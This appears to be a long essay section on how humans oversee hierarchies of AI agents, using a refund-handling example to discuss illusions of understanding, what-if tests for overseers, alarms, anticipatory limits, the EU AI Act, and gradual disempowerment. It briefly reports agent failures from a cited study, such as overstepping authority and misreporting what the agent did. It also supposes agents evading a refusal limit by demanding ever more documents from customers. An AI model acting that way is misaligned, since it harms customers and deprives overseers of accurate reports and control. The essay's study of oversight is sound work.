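Groups can also lose track of where their information came from. Hazlett notes that someone who believes something on another person's word may refer requests for evidence to that person. This works only if someone in the chain has evidence other than testimony. In an agent hierarchy, the chain could be circular. The overseer might rely on her assistant, the assistant on the top agent's summary, and the top agent on a note the overseer wrote last month. All three would agree about why refusals rose, though none had looked at a single claim.

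## How to tell whether an overseer understands

An overseer whose only evidence is a circular chain of reports could still sincerely tell her company that she understands why refusals rose. If the company takes her word for it, it is relying on her feeling of understanding, which psychologists have found to be a poor guide to whether people know how things work. The company should instead ask her questions whose answers it can check.

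### People overrate how well they understand mechanisms

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, participants first saw poor, middling and thorough examples of an explanation of how a crossbow works. After rating all 48 items, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

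People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) reports an effect of 0.49 standard deviations in two of the original studies. The effect was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. So what an overseer says about her own knowledge is better evidence that she knows the refusal rate than that she understands what produces it.

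Ylikoski reports that one of several causes Keil suggested is that people who see what a part does may assume they also understand the smaller parts inside it. Someone who knows what a car's brakes are for can feel she understands brake lines and brake pads too. Similarly, an overseer who knows what her 10 managers do might feel she knows what the 1,000 case agents do.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. An overseer who can find any figure on her dashboard could easily mistake that skill for an understanding of how the refund operation works.

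Other people's understanding can also make us overrate our own. *You Understand, So I Understand* reports an experiment in which participants rated their understanding of scientific information at 3.11 on average when told that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when told that scientists didn't. An overseer may likewise feel well informed because their engineers understand the system.

Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. They also found that power made people more overconfident in general but had little effect on this illusion. Putting someone in charge of the agents may therefore not make her much worse at judging her own understanding.

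Why ratings fall is less clear. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices and explain one of them. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the explained device and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the other five. In a second experiment, some participants copied out a description of a bedroom instead, and their ratings still fell from 3.56 to 3.37, about half the drop among people who had explained a device.

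Some of the drop therefore seems to come from rating the same things twice. Another possible cause Wilson mentions is that extreme first ratings tend to move towards the average when people repeat them. But low ratings should then rise as high ones fall, so this wouldn't explain a fall in the overall average.

These results limit what a company can learn from the method. A person who fails to explain a zipper and then lowers her rating of how well she understands snow hasn't discovered anything about snow. Likewise, asking an overseer to explain one part of the refund operation might make her more modest about all of it, but it wouldn't show which part she had wrong. Wilson found that such modesty partly lasts for a week.

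### Experts and people who rely on AI

Training doesn't necessarily protect people from overestimating their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics in their own field, but not everyday topics such as how Wi-Fi works. Ylikoski hypothesizes that scientists are prone to the same illusion. He found little research on scientists themselves, but his reasons are plausible. Keil's participants could compare their explanations with an expert's. A scientist working on an unsolved problem has no correct explanation to consult, and the overseer of a new agent hierarchy may not have one either.

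Ylikoski adds that familiar things don't seem puzzling. If refusals had been at 8% for a year, the overseer might never have asked why, and could have mistaken familiarity with the figure for understanding it. He recommends making explanations more explicit. For example, she could ask why one thing happened rather than a specific alternative, and write out the explanation as an argument to expose its assumptions. This would help her notice a missing step, though he admits it wouldn't reveal circular reasoning.

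*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI tools create risks beyond the illusion of explanatory depth. One is an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those their AI tools can test. An overseer whose assistant searches case records might similarly examine every explanation the records could support but not think to phone a customer.

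They also describe an "illusion of objectivity", in which scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, even though it reflects its training data and the people who built it. If the refund overseer asked an assistant whether the case agents' refusals were reasonable, she might treat its answer as neutral although the assistant was trained much as the agents were.

Messeri and Crockett argue from earlier research and don't measure how many scientists have these illusions. But they cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when they had a heavy workload or a difficult task, and an overseer has both. They also doubt that better AI models would solve the problem, because people may question a more convincing assistant even less.

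### When partial understanding is an illusion

Nobody understands a large system completely, so it matters whether incomplete understanding already counts as an illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) uses "illusion" broadly. It says that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that a model's accurate predictions make this worse because people take them as a sign that they know the causes.

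In the 1690s, someone asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation would have led to wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. A company that checked only his answer would not have found the flaw in his explanation.

Another example concerns the average number of children per family in Canada in the 1970s:

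| Language spoken at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

French-speaking families were larger on average both in Quebec and elsewhere, but smaller in Canada as a whole, because 85.3% of them lived in Quebec, where families in both language groups were smaller. Shiffrin and colleagues use such cases to show how hard it is to understand even simple data. But someone who knows only the national averages isn't necessarily under an illusion. Those averages correctly describe Canada, and she is mistaken only if she assumes that the same difference holds within each province.

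Several replies criticise how broadly Shiffrin and colleagues use the term "illusion of understanding". *Scientific Misunderstanding* says that they don't specify the term well enough and rely on too narrow a view of explanation. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* adds that their essay's imprecision may itself encourage illusions. *All illusions are wrong, but some are useful* accepts the broad use but draws a different lesson from it. It argues that if no theory is free of illusion, scientists should try to create the best illusions they can, and that the danger is complacency.

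Messeri and Crockett's definition is more useful for oversight. They say that illusions of understanding arise from "incorrect beliefs about the nature of one's understanding". An overseer who uses four variables and knows that they may fail during a product recall has limited understanding but no illusion about it. Her colleague may use the same variables and feel sure that they cover a recall. The two would give identical answers about ordinary weeks, so a good test should also check how confident they are and where they think their knowledge ends.

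### Tests that don't rely on self-report

What people say they understand can differ a lot from what tests show. In an international survey in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, over 70% of participants first said they could explain climate change. Only 41% could identify the definition and explanation that scientists most widely accept, even with just three options for each.

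Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose judging people's understanding of AI systems by their abilities. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) applies the proposal to software requirements, so that a person understands something if and only if she has at least one of the abilities related to understanding it. These abilities range from recognising information to designing something with it. The condition is very lenient, since an overseer who could only recognise the refund rule might meet it. The approach becomes useful once a company decides which abilities the job needs.

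Barman, Caron, Claassen and de Regt propose testing people and machines with three levels of question. The first level covers information, such as "What is the refusal rate?" The second covers explanation, such as "Why did the rate rise?" The third and most demanding level covers how things would differ in other circumstances, such as "What would the rate be if the company had frozen the refund rule?"

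*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also sorts questions into three classes, but ranks them differently. It groups what-if questions with questions about how an event happened, and treats why-questions as the hardest because answering them means imagining that past events had not occurred. Why-questions may require the hardest reasoning, but in an exam an overseer can answer one by repeating what an engineer told her, whereas she has to use that information to answer a new what-if question.

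STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started to test whether authors understand their papers. Each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting must come with a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

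An author preparing the video could discover what she can't explain, as participants did in Rozenblit and Keil's experiment. The video gives the committee weaker evidence that she understands, because she can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt to ask her questions. A company with only a few overseers can question each of them in person.

### Predicting what an AI system will do

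Researchers often test whether people understand an AI system by asking them to predict its output. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after reading explanations of it, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

Explanations don't all help equally. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to four groups and asked them to estimate an AI's predictions. One group saw no explanation, and another saw scores for how much each input mattered. The other two saw counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the input that would change the output. One of these groups saw single values and the other saw ranges. Only the people who saw ranges understood the model significantly better than those who saw no explanation.

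A range may help because it covers more cases. For the refund operation, "refusals would be 8% if the rule were at 1" covers only one setting. From "refusals would stay between 8% and 11% if the rule were anywhere from 1 to 2," the overseer also learns what to expect at 1.5.

*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) distinguishes between feeling able to predict a system and actually being able to predict it. The system in the study classified sentences as positive or negative, using an estimate for each word. When the researchers added noise to these estimates, participants predicted the system's output less accurately but didn't feel it had become less predictable. The researchers suggest that participants felt they understood the system because they already had their own opinions about the sentences. An experienced claims handler plausibly faces the same risk, since she knows which claims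 she would refuse and may assume the agents would refuse the same ones.

Even professionals can read too much into an explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies in which data scientists misread explanations, and others in which non-experts took an explanation of one decision to describe how the whole model works. An overseer who can explain one refused claim could wrongly assume that the same explanation applies to the other 99,999 decisions that day, so the company should test her on cases that no explanation has covered.

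### Twenty questions for the refund overseer

Suppose the cost target (C) is 2, the refund rule (T) is 5, second review (E) covers 20 claims per thousand, and 20% of claims are refused (R). As before, the true equations are T = 1 + 2C, R = 5 + 3T and E = 40 − 10C, while the logs fit the misleading line R = 32 − 0.6E. The company asks the overseer 20 what-if questions, and for each she says whether refusals would rise, fall or stay the same.

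The questions have to be precise. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes a set of what-if questions for testing language models. The researchers excluded questions that didn't state a clear change or were too vague to mark. "What if we were more generous?" would be excluded for both reasons. A better question is "What would happen to refusals if we lowered the cost target from 2 to 0 but kept the rule at 5?"

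| Change | Questions | Example, starting from C = 2 | Refusals by the logs | Refusals by the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target and let everything else follow | 10 | Set C to 1 | 14% | 14% |
| Change only second review | 3 | Set E to 40 | 8% | 20% |
| Change only the rule | 3 | Set T to 3 | 20% | 14% |
| Change the target but freeze the rule | 2 | Set C to 0, keep T at 5 | 8% | 20% |
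| Change the target but freeze second review | 2 | Set C to 0, keep E at 20 | 20% | 8% |

The logs and the causal model give the same answers to the ten questions in the top row and different answers to the other ten. Someone who answers from the logs therefore scores 10 out of 20. If all 20 questions had been like those in the top row, she would have scored 20, and the company would have learned nothing about whether she knew the causes.

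An overseer's mistakes also show what she is missing. Suppose another overseer knows only that the cost target raises refusals, and that R = 8 + 6C. She gets the top row right. She can also tell that second review makes no difference while the target stays the same, and that freezing second review doesn't stop a lower target from reducing refusals. She scores 15. All five of her mistakes concern the rule, so the company can teach her what the rule does instead of repeating the whole course.

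The company should separately mark the ten questions on which the logs are misleading. Someone who guesses has a one in three chance on each, and so only about a 0.3% chance of getting at least eight right. The overseer who knows only about the target gets five. A pass mark of eight on these questions would fail her and almost anyone who guesses, but she would pass if the company only set an overall pass mark of 15.

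The test can also measure an illusion of understanding if the overseer says how sure she is of each answer. If the overseer who follows the logs is 90% sure every time, she expects to get 18 of the 20 questions right but gets only 10. Another person who scores 10 but marks the difficult answers as guesses knows just as little, though she is more likely to ask for help. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) warns that explanations can make people feel they understand a system and mistake that feeling for the ability to intervene in it. To test for this ability, ten of the questions are about choosing the right intervention.

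The overseer should take the test with and without her AI assistant, because the company needs to know how well she does when the assistant is wrong or unavailable. The assistant should give wrong answers in some of the tests. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often explanations led people to trust wrong answers. People who already knew how to solve a problem judged most accurately when they saw only the AI's solution. People who were somewhat familiar with the problem but not confident did best when they saw points for and against the solution. For them, a summary of the AI's reasoning was the worst kind of explanation. A company could use these results to choose how the assistant presents its answers to each overseer.

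### What the test would miss

The company can mark the overseer's answers only if it knows what effect each change would have. In this example the equations give the effects, but for a real hierarchy the company would have to try the changes on a few teams or on a copy of the agents. Without such a test, the examiner might rely on the same misleading logs the overseer was given, and so mark her wrong when she is right.

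The test also misses errors of size, because overseers only have to predict the direction of each change. Suppose an engineer retrains the agents so that R = 5 + 2T. With the rule at 5, refusals are now 15%, and setting the rule to 1 would reduce them to 7%. An overseer who still uses the old equation expects a fall from 20% to 8%. She still gets every direction right and scores 20, so the company should ask for some figures and repeat the test whenever the agents change.

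A high score also doesn't show how an overseer reached her answers. Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that understanding takes not just abilities but skills, which people can learn and to some extent control. An overseer might learn from a practice test that second review never matters, and then answer questions about it correctly without knowing why. New questions would help reveal this, as would asking her to explain a few of her answers.

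All 20 questions also involve only the same four variables, so they don't test whether she knows that a product recall might change how the operation works, or that a team lead might set its own rule. The company could add a few questions whose best answer is "we can't tell from this model" and ask her what she would need to find out.

Finally, the examiner tells her what to think about, such as what would happen if the company froze the refund rule. In her daily work, she has to notice that something has changed and decide which question to ask, perhaps while a dozen other figures are changing too. To test that, the company could plant a harmless fault in a simulated day's records without telling her and see whether she finds it.

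## Which account fits which oversight task

Someone who oversees a hierarchy of AI agents has at least five tasks: noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, choosing a correction, setting aims and limits in advance, and answering for the outcome. These tasks need different kinds of understanding, so preparing an overseer for one may leave her unprepared for the rest. For example, an overseer who finds a planted fault has shown that she can notice a problem, but not that she can explain or fix it.

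### Noticing that something is wrong

To notice a fault, an overseer has to know what normally happens and see that something different is happening now. Suppose each of the 1,000 case agents normally refuses about 8% of its 100 daily claims, and one faulty agent starts refusing 20%. Software can raise an alarm whenever an agent refuses a certain number of claims in a day. If the daily numbers otherwise vary only by chance, two possible settings work like this:

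| Alarm goes off at | False alarms | Chance of catching the faulty agent on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 refusals | about 6 a day | 87% |
| 20 refusals | about 1 every 9 days | 54% |

The overseer can choose between these settings without knowing what makes an agent refuse claims. She only has to weigh the trouble of false alarms against the harm of missing a fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring this way, as detecting a signal among noise. It says the overseer can succeed only if she has the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly.

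Interpreting the figures takes some knowledge of the work the agents do. Refusals might rise because the agents are faulty or because a gang is submitting false claims, and only someone who knows a little about refunds would think of both. An alarm also covers only what somebody decided to measure.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied the problems people have when they delegate work to agents. From 163,487 Reddit posts, they drew up 23 categories of failure, such as overstepping authority, misreporting what the agent did, and running for hours without progress. They then questioned 73 experienced users, who rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only found it plausible.

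These are opinions about noticing, not tests of it, and anyone who remembers a failure must have noticed it at least once. But if the opinions are roughly right, an overseer can't assume she will notice the worst faults. That is a reason to show her examples of serious failures, which she might not otherwise see for years.

### Finding the cause and choosing a correction

Finding the cause takes understanding-why. To explain the rise in refusals, the overseer has to rule out second review as the cause, and knowing which figures moved together isn't enough for that. But she doesn't need to understand the whole operation.

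It is tempting to think that she can then choose the right correction. In the earlier example, with the cost target at 2 and refusals at 20%, two corrections would bring refusals back to 8%:

| Correction | Refusals (R) | Second review (E) | Cost target (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the target to 0 | 8% | 40 per thousand | 0 |
| Set the rule to 1 | 8% | 20 per thousand | 2 |

The correction in the first row adds 2,000 second reviews a day. The overseer can't foresee this from the cause of the rise, because second review played no part in the rise. She has to know everything important that the cost target affects. The correction in the second row avoids the extra reviews, but it leaves the top agent with a savings target that it can no longer meet by refusing claims. The overseer should therefore also ask where the agent would look for savings instead.

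Woodward's account of understanding fits this task best because it concerns what would change if someone intervened. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, though they don't draw on Woodward. They think an effective overseer has to know how she can influence a system, what each possible intervention would do, and which effects are most desirable. Understanding why the problem arose gives her only part of that knowledge.

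### Setting aims and limits in advance

In an operation that makes 100,000 decisions a day, many corrections come too late for the customers affected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that people may be unable to oversee systems of many agents in real time, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, where "anticipatory oversight" means that a person sets the terms on which an agent acts, inspects what it did, and then revises the terms.

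In their example, the head of a research group has an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. But after a week, a disproportionate number of the declined meetings are with students she has a duty to supervise, because students tend to ask at short notice. She wouldn't discover this by checking decisions one at a time, and if she approved every message herself, she would have no use for the secretary.

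Baum and colleagues recommend writing a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. They leave systems with many agents for later work, so the following agenda for the refund operation goes beyond their paper:

- Purposes: pay valid claims promptly, and save money where this doesn't conflict with paying them.
- Boundaries on what the agents may do: no agent may set the refund rule above 3.
- Considerations for cases that the rules don't settle: a customer shouldn't lose a refund because a storm delayed the post.
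- Conditions for handing a decision to a person: the top agent must stop and ask if refusals pass 15% on any day.

By the equation R = 5 + 3T, the limit on the rule should keep refusals at or below 14%. But the overseer also has to consider what the agents might do when the limit stops them from meeting the cost target. They could ask customers for more and more documents until many gave up, which wouldn't show up in the refusal rate. She couldn't learn this from last week's incident. Limits have to cover events that haven't happened yet, so a set of explained incidents isn't enough. She needs objectual understanding of the operation and knowledge of where her model of it stops working.

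Even an excellent dependency model isn't enough for her to decide what to aim for. She can use it to see that setting the rule to 1 leads to 8% refusals and setting it to 3 leads to 14%, but not to judge which of these treats customers fairly. For that, she has to understand what the company owes its customers and why. Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to write all of this down at the first attempt, since most reasons have exceptions that people recognise only when a case arises. The research leader, for example, might discover how much she cares about supervision only when she sees the pattern of declined meetings.

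Baum and colleagues therefore set three requirements for the technology. People must be able to express the agenda as reasons that allow exceptions, compare the agents' records with it, and revise it without retraining the agents every time. They think present systems probably don't meet these requirements in full. They conclude that if anticipatory oversight is necessary for high-risk agents, people should delay deploying such agents until the systems meet the requirements. They also admit that a company could write an agenda and hold regular inspections without controlling anything.

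### Answering for the outcome

After the rise in refusals, a customer or a regulator may demand an explanation. Baum and colleagues distinguish answerability, a duty to give reasons, from blame. An overseer could answer by showing that the refusals were right, that she had a good excuse, that the harm lay outside her role or that the agents didn't cause it. If none of these is true, she can still acknowledge the harm and apologise.

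Baum and colleagues call this answerability "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can't be answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to foresee. They reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against harms of that type. This reply is persuasive if the overseer set the limits herself, but less so if the finance director set them and the overseer had no power to change them.

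A good answer requires understanding-why and a grasp of the reasons behind the limits. An overseer who knows only that a claim failed the refund rule can't tell a customer why the rule is so strict. She doesn't need to understand the parts of the operation that had no bearing on the claim. A lack of understanding makes the answer worse, but the company still has a duty to give the customer one, even if nobody there can work it out.

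| Task | What the overseer needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | Knowing-that: what is normal and what has changed | An overall average, which can hide one faulty agent |
| Finding the cause | Understanding-why: what made the difference and what didn't | Knowing which figures changed together |
| Choosing a correction | The ability to say what each available action would change, including side effects | Understanding why the problem arose |
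| Setting aims and limits | Objectual understanding, including where her model fails, and a grasp of what the company owes people | Explanations of past incidents |
| Answering for the outcome | Understanding-why, and the reasons for the limits | Knowing that the agents followed the rule |

One person doesn't have to do all five, since a group can understand something together if its members know whom to ask. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight among people who check outputs as they appear, people who watch trends and redesign the system, and people who enforce laws and contracts. A company that divides the work this way should make sure that the people who choose corrections hear from the people who found the cause.

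### What existing standards require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not apply yet. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (EUR-Lex), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Most systems already in use by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

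A shop's refund desk probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, but Article 14 is still a useful standard to compare it with. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies.
2. Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI outputs.
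3. Interpret the outputs correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or override its output.
5. Intervene, or stop it safely.

The list covers noticing well, but it covers correction mainly as a power to act. It doesn't explicitly require the overseer to find out why something went wrong or to know what her intervention would do. If she stops the refund operation, 100,000 customers a day get no answer, and she can't tell whether this is safer than refusing 20% of them unless she can answer what-if questions about both. A regulator could read "properly understand" as including such questions, but the wording leaves this open.

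*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats awareness of over-reliance and proper understanding of the system as parts of effective oversight under the Act, so a compliance test would have to cover both. Article 14 sets no minimum standard for either. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, and suggest that writing the agenda could fall under Article 26, which covers the duties of organisations that use AI systems.

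Another standard, meaningful human control, comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Baum and colleagues describe it as having two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation to understand its capabilities and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for what it does.

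A system can respond to some reasons and miss others. A self-driving car might respond perfectly to reasons for braking or changing lanes, yet ignore its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Case agents might likewise respond to every missing receipt but ignore the company's aim of being fair. The company could test this with one of Woodward's what-if questions, using a human reason as the variable. It would change its instructions about fairness and see whether the agents' decisions change.

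The tracing condition matters because a hierarchy could pass the tracking test without anyone understanding it. But the condition doesn't specify how much the responsible person must understand. A designer who knows what the case agents can do might satisfy it and still be unable to choose between the two corrections for the rise in refusals.

Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have the power to make a difference, know enough about her situation, be in control of her own actions, and intend to reduce the risks. The knowledge they require closely matches the knowledge needed for the correction task, since it includes the effects of possible interventions. They think she needs only enough knowledge to achieve her aims, not perfect knowledge, so somebody still has to work out how much is enough.

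*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes doing this when a company designs the system. Its "understanding requirement" specifies who should understand what, for what purpose, how deeply and with what help. In the refund operation, for example, the overseer on duty might need to be able to predict, without her AI assistant, how each setting she controls would change refusals and second reviews, so that she can choose a correction. The finance director would have a different requirement because he sets the target and has to answer for it.

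Zhu and colleagues illustrate their approach with two invented cases and have no evidence yet that it works. Their approach is the easiest of the standards described here to combine with the five tasks, because the company must first state what the understanding is for. It would also give the company something definite to test.

### Is evidence of reliability enough?

Some philosophers would say most of this understanding is unnecessary. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek call a process epistemically opaque to a person who can't access and survey every step of its justification. The refund operation is opaque to everyone in this sense. Durán and Formanek hold that people can still be justified in trusting an opaque computer process if they have good evidence that it is reliable.

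According to Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025), such evidence can come from formal methods, performance measurements, the competence of experts and the research culture behind an algorithm. People can examine all of these without seeing how the algorithm works inside. Durán gives the example of an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals. He argues that someone who demands only transparency would have to accept its verdicts once she could see its workings, whereas evidence about reliability would show that nobody should trust it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan has similarly argued that people who ask for interpretable algorithms usually want something else, such as accuracy or fairness, and can often check for it directly.

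This view is very useful to an overseer. If she checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all decisions are wrong, without knowing anything about cost targets. Medicine often works similarly. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) points out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding its mechanism.

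The overseer could even correct a fault without understanding it. When refusals jump, she could restore every setting to the previous week's value and see whether refusals fall. This would be a sensible first move in an emergency, but it would undo the savings and any useful changes made that week. It also wouldn't help with a new situation, such as a product recall, for which no earlier settings had worked.

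Her 300 decisions have a similar limit, since she can learn little about a recall from a sample of ordinary weeks. The result also depends on what she counts as a mistake. If she marked the decisions against the refund rule, the operation could have scored 100% even in the week when refusals jumped. A defender of the reliability view could reply that she should mark them against what a fair-minded expert would have decided. That is a much better test, but it requires people who understand what fairness to customers involves.

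Heidari and Mohseni respond to the claim, which they attribute to Ortmann, that relying on AI requires only established reliability. One of their replies, that science aims at understanding for its own sake, doesn't help the refund overseer, whose job isn't to advance science. Another is more relevant to her work. They argue that an AI system's past accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate in new areas or that it pursues people's aims. To confirm either, people need "a check that does not rest wholly on the systems being checked".

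The check might itself be an AI system of proven reliability. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faults will get past both. If they run on the same language model and have the same blind spots, the figure might still be 10%. Someone has to know enough about the monitors to judge which case is more likely.

This is a good reason to require some human understanding, but it doesn't show that anyone must understand all 1,111 agents. The overseer could phone 50 customers whose claims the agents had refused and ask what happened. She would understand that check completely, and it wouldn't rely on the agents' records. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this argument would be weaker if people could verify independently that AI systems share their aims.

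Evidence of reliability is therefore enough for much fault detection and for deciding to leave a steady operation alone. It helps much less when an overseer has to choose a correction in new conditions, set limits on things that haven't happened yet, or explain to a customer why the rule is fair.

### Understanding without authority or time

An overseer might understand the refund operation perfectly and still be unable to change it. Suppose it runs day and night and the stricter rule produces 500 extra refusals an hour. She needs six hours to find the cause and then waits two days for the finance director to approve a correction. By then the agents have refused 27,000 extra claims. Training that halved the time she took to find the cause would prevent 1,500 of these refusals, while permission to suspend the rule as soon as she found the cause would prevent 24,000.

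Sterz and colleagues likewise argue, in general terms, that an overseer must be able to make a real difference, and that observing a system or having a stop button that doesn't work is not enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* adds that she must have the necessary permissions, skills and willingness to act, and that the intervention must be feasible in the time available. If she is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to do so, her presence creates an illusion of control, and she may become a scapegoat when something goes wrong. Zhu and colleagues also think accountability requires authority, access to evidence and a chance to respond, as well as understanding.

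Lack of authority may also affect how much overseers feel they know. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants supervised a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This doesn't show that powerless overseers actually know less, but people who feel ignorant and uninvolved may have little reason to keep learning about the system.

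The objection shows that understanding isn't enough, but an overseer still needs it. An overseer of the refund operation with full authority and no understanding might order 2,000 more second reviews a day, which wouldn't reduce refusals. Understanding also helps an overseer who can't change the rule, because they can explain the problem to someone who can, and a precise explanation is harder to dismiss than a complaint that refusals look high.

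In the example, the company would do best to let her suspend a new rule for a day on her own authority. She would only need to know that refusals jumped after the rule changed. She could then look for the cause without the rule harming more customers, and make a permanent correction only once she understands what it would do.

### A slow loss of influence

All five tasks assume that something recognisable goes wrong or might go wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power or causing an obvious disaster. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and participation. As AI takes over more of that work, this dependence weakens, and people may find it harder to make these social systems serve human interests.

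The refund operation shows how this might look inside one company. Suppose people still decide the 1,000 hardest claims a day. Every month, tests show that agents can handle some of these claims at least as well as people, and the company hands over 5% of the claims people still decide. After two years people decide about 290 a day, and after five years about 46. The overseer could examine every handover and find no fault, because each was justified on its own.

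Understanding-why could even mislead her here, since she would have a correct and reassuring explanation for each step. To see the problem, she would have to look at the whole course of events and ask a different what-if question: how much, and how quickly, would the operation change if people wanted it to work differently? This question applies the tracking condition over several years. A company could ask it every year and compare the answers, although Kulveit and colleagues don't propose this test.

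The people who might notice the change could also be losing the skills to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that relying on AI reduces practice and erodes the expertise overseers need. For Heidari and Mohseni, a community's understanding includes its ability to keep using its skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system. The company could preserve some of that ability by having people decide a random sample of hard claims, even if this costs more and perhaps leads to a few more mistakes than leaving those claims to the agents.

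If refund decisions are as good as before, people have perhaps lost very little. For larger matters, Heidari and Mohseni compare the situation to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens' deliberating and voting. This is a strong reason for people to keep deciding what governments and public institutions should aim at, but a weak reason to keep checking individual refunds.

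Overseers within any one company may also be unable to see the loss. If 1,000 retailers each hand over their hardest claims, every overseer sees a sensible local change, but customers as a group may no longer have anyone they can persuade. Understanding that would require a model of the whole market, including competitors and the law, and no overseer is responsible for this. A retailer that noticed and kept people in charge might lose business to cheaper rivals, so correcting the trend would probably take rules that apply to all retailers.
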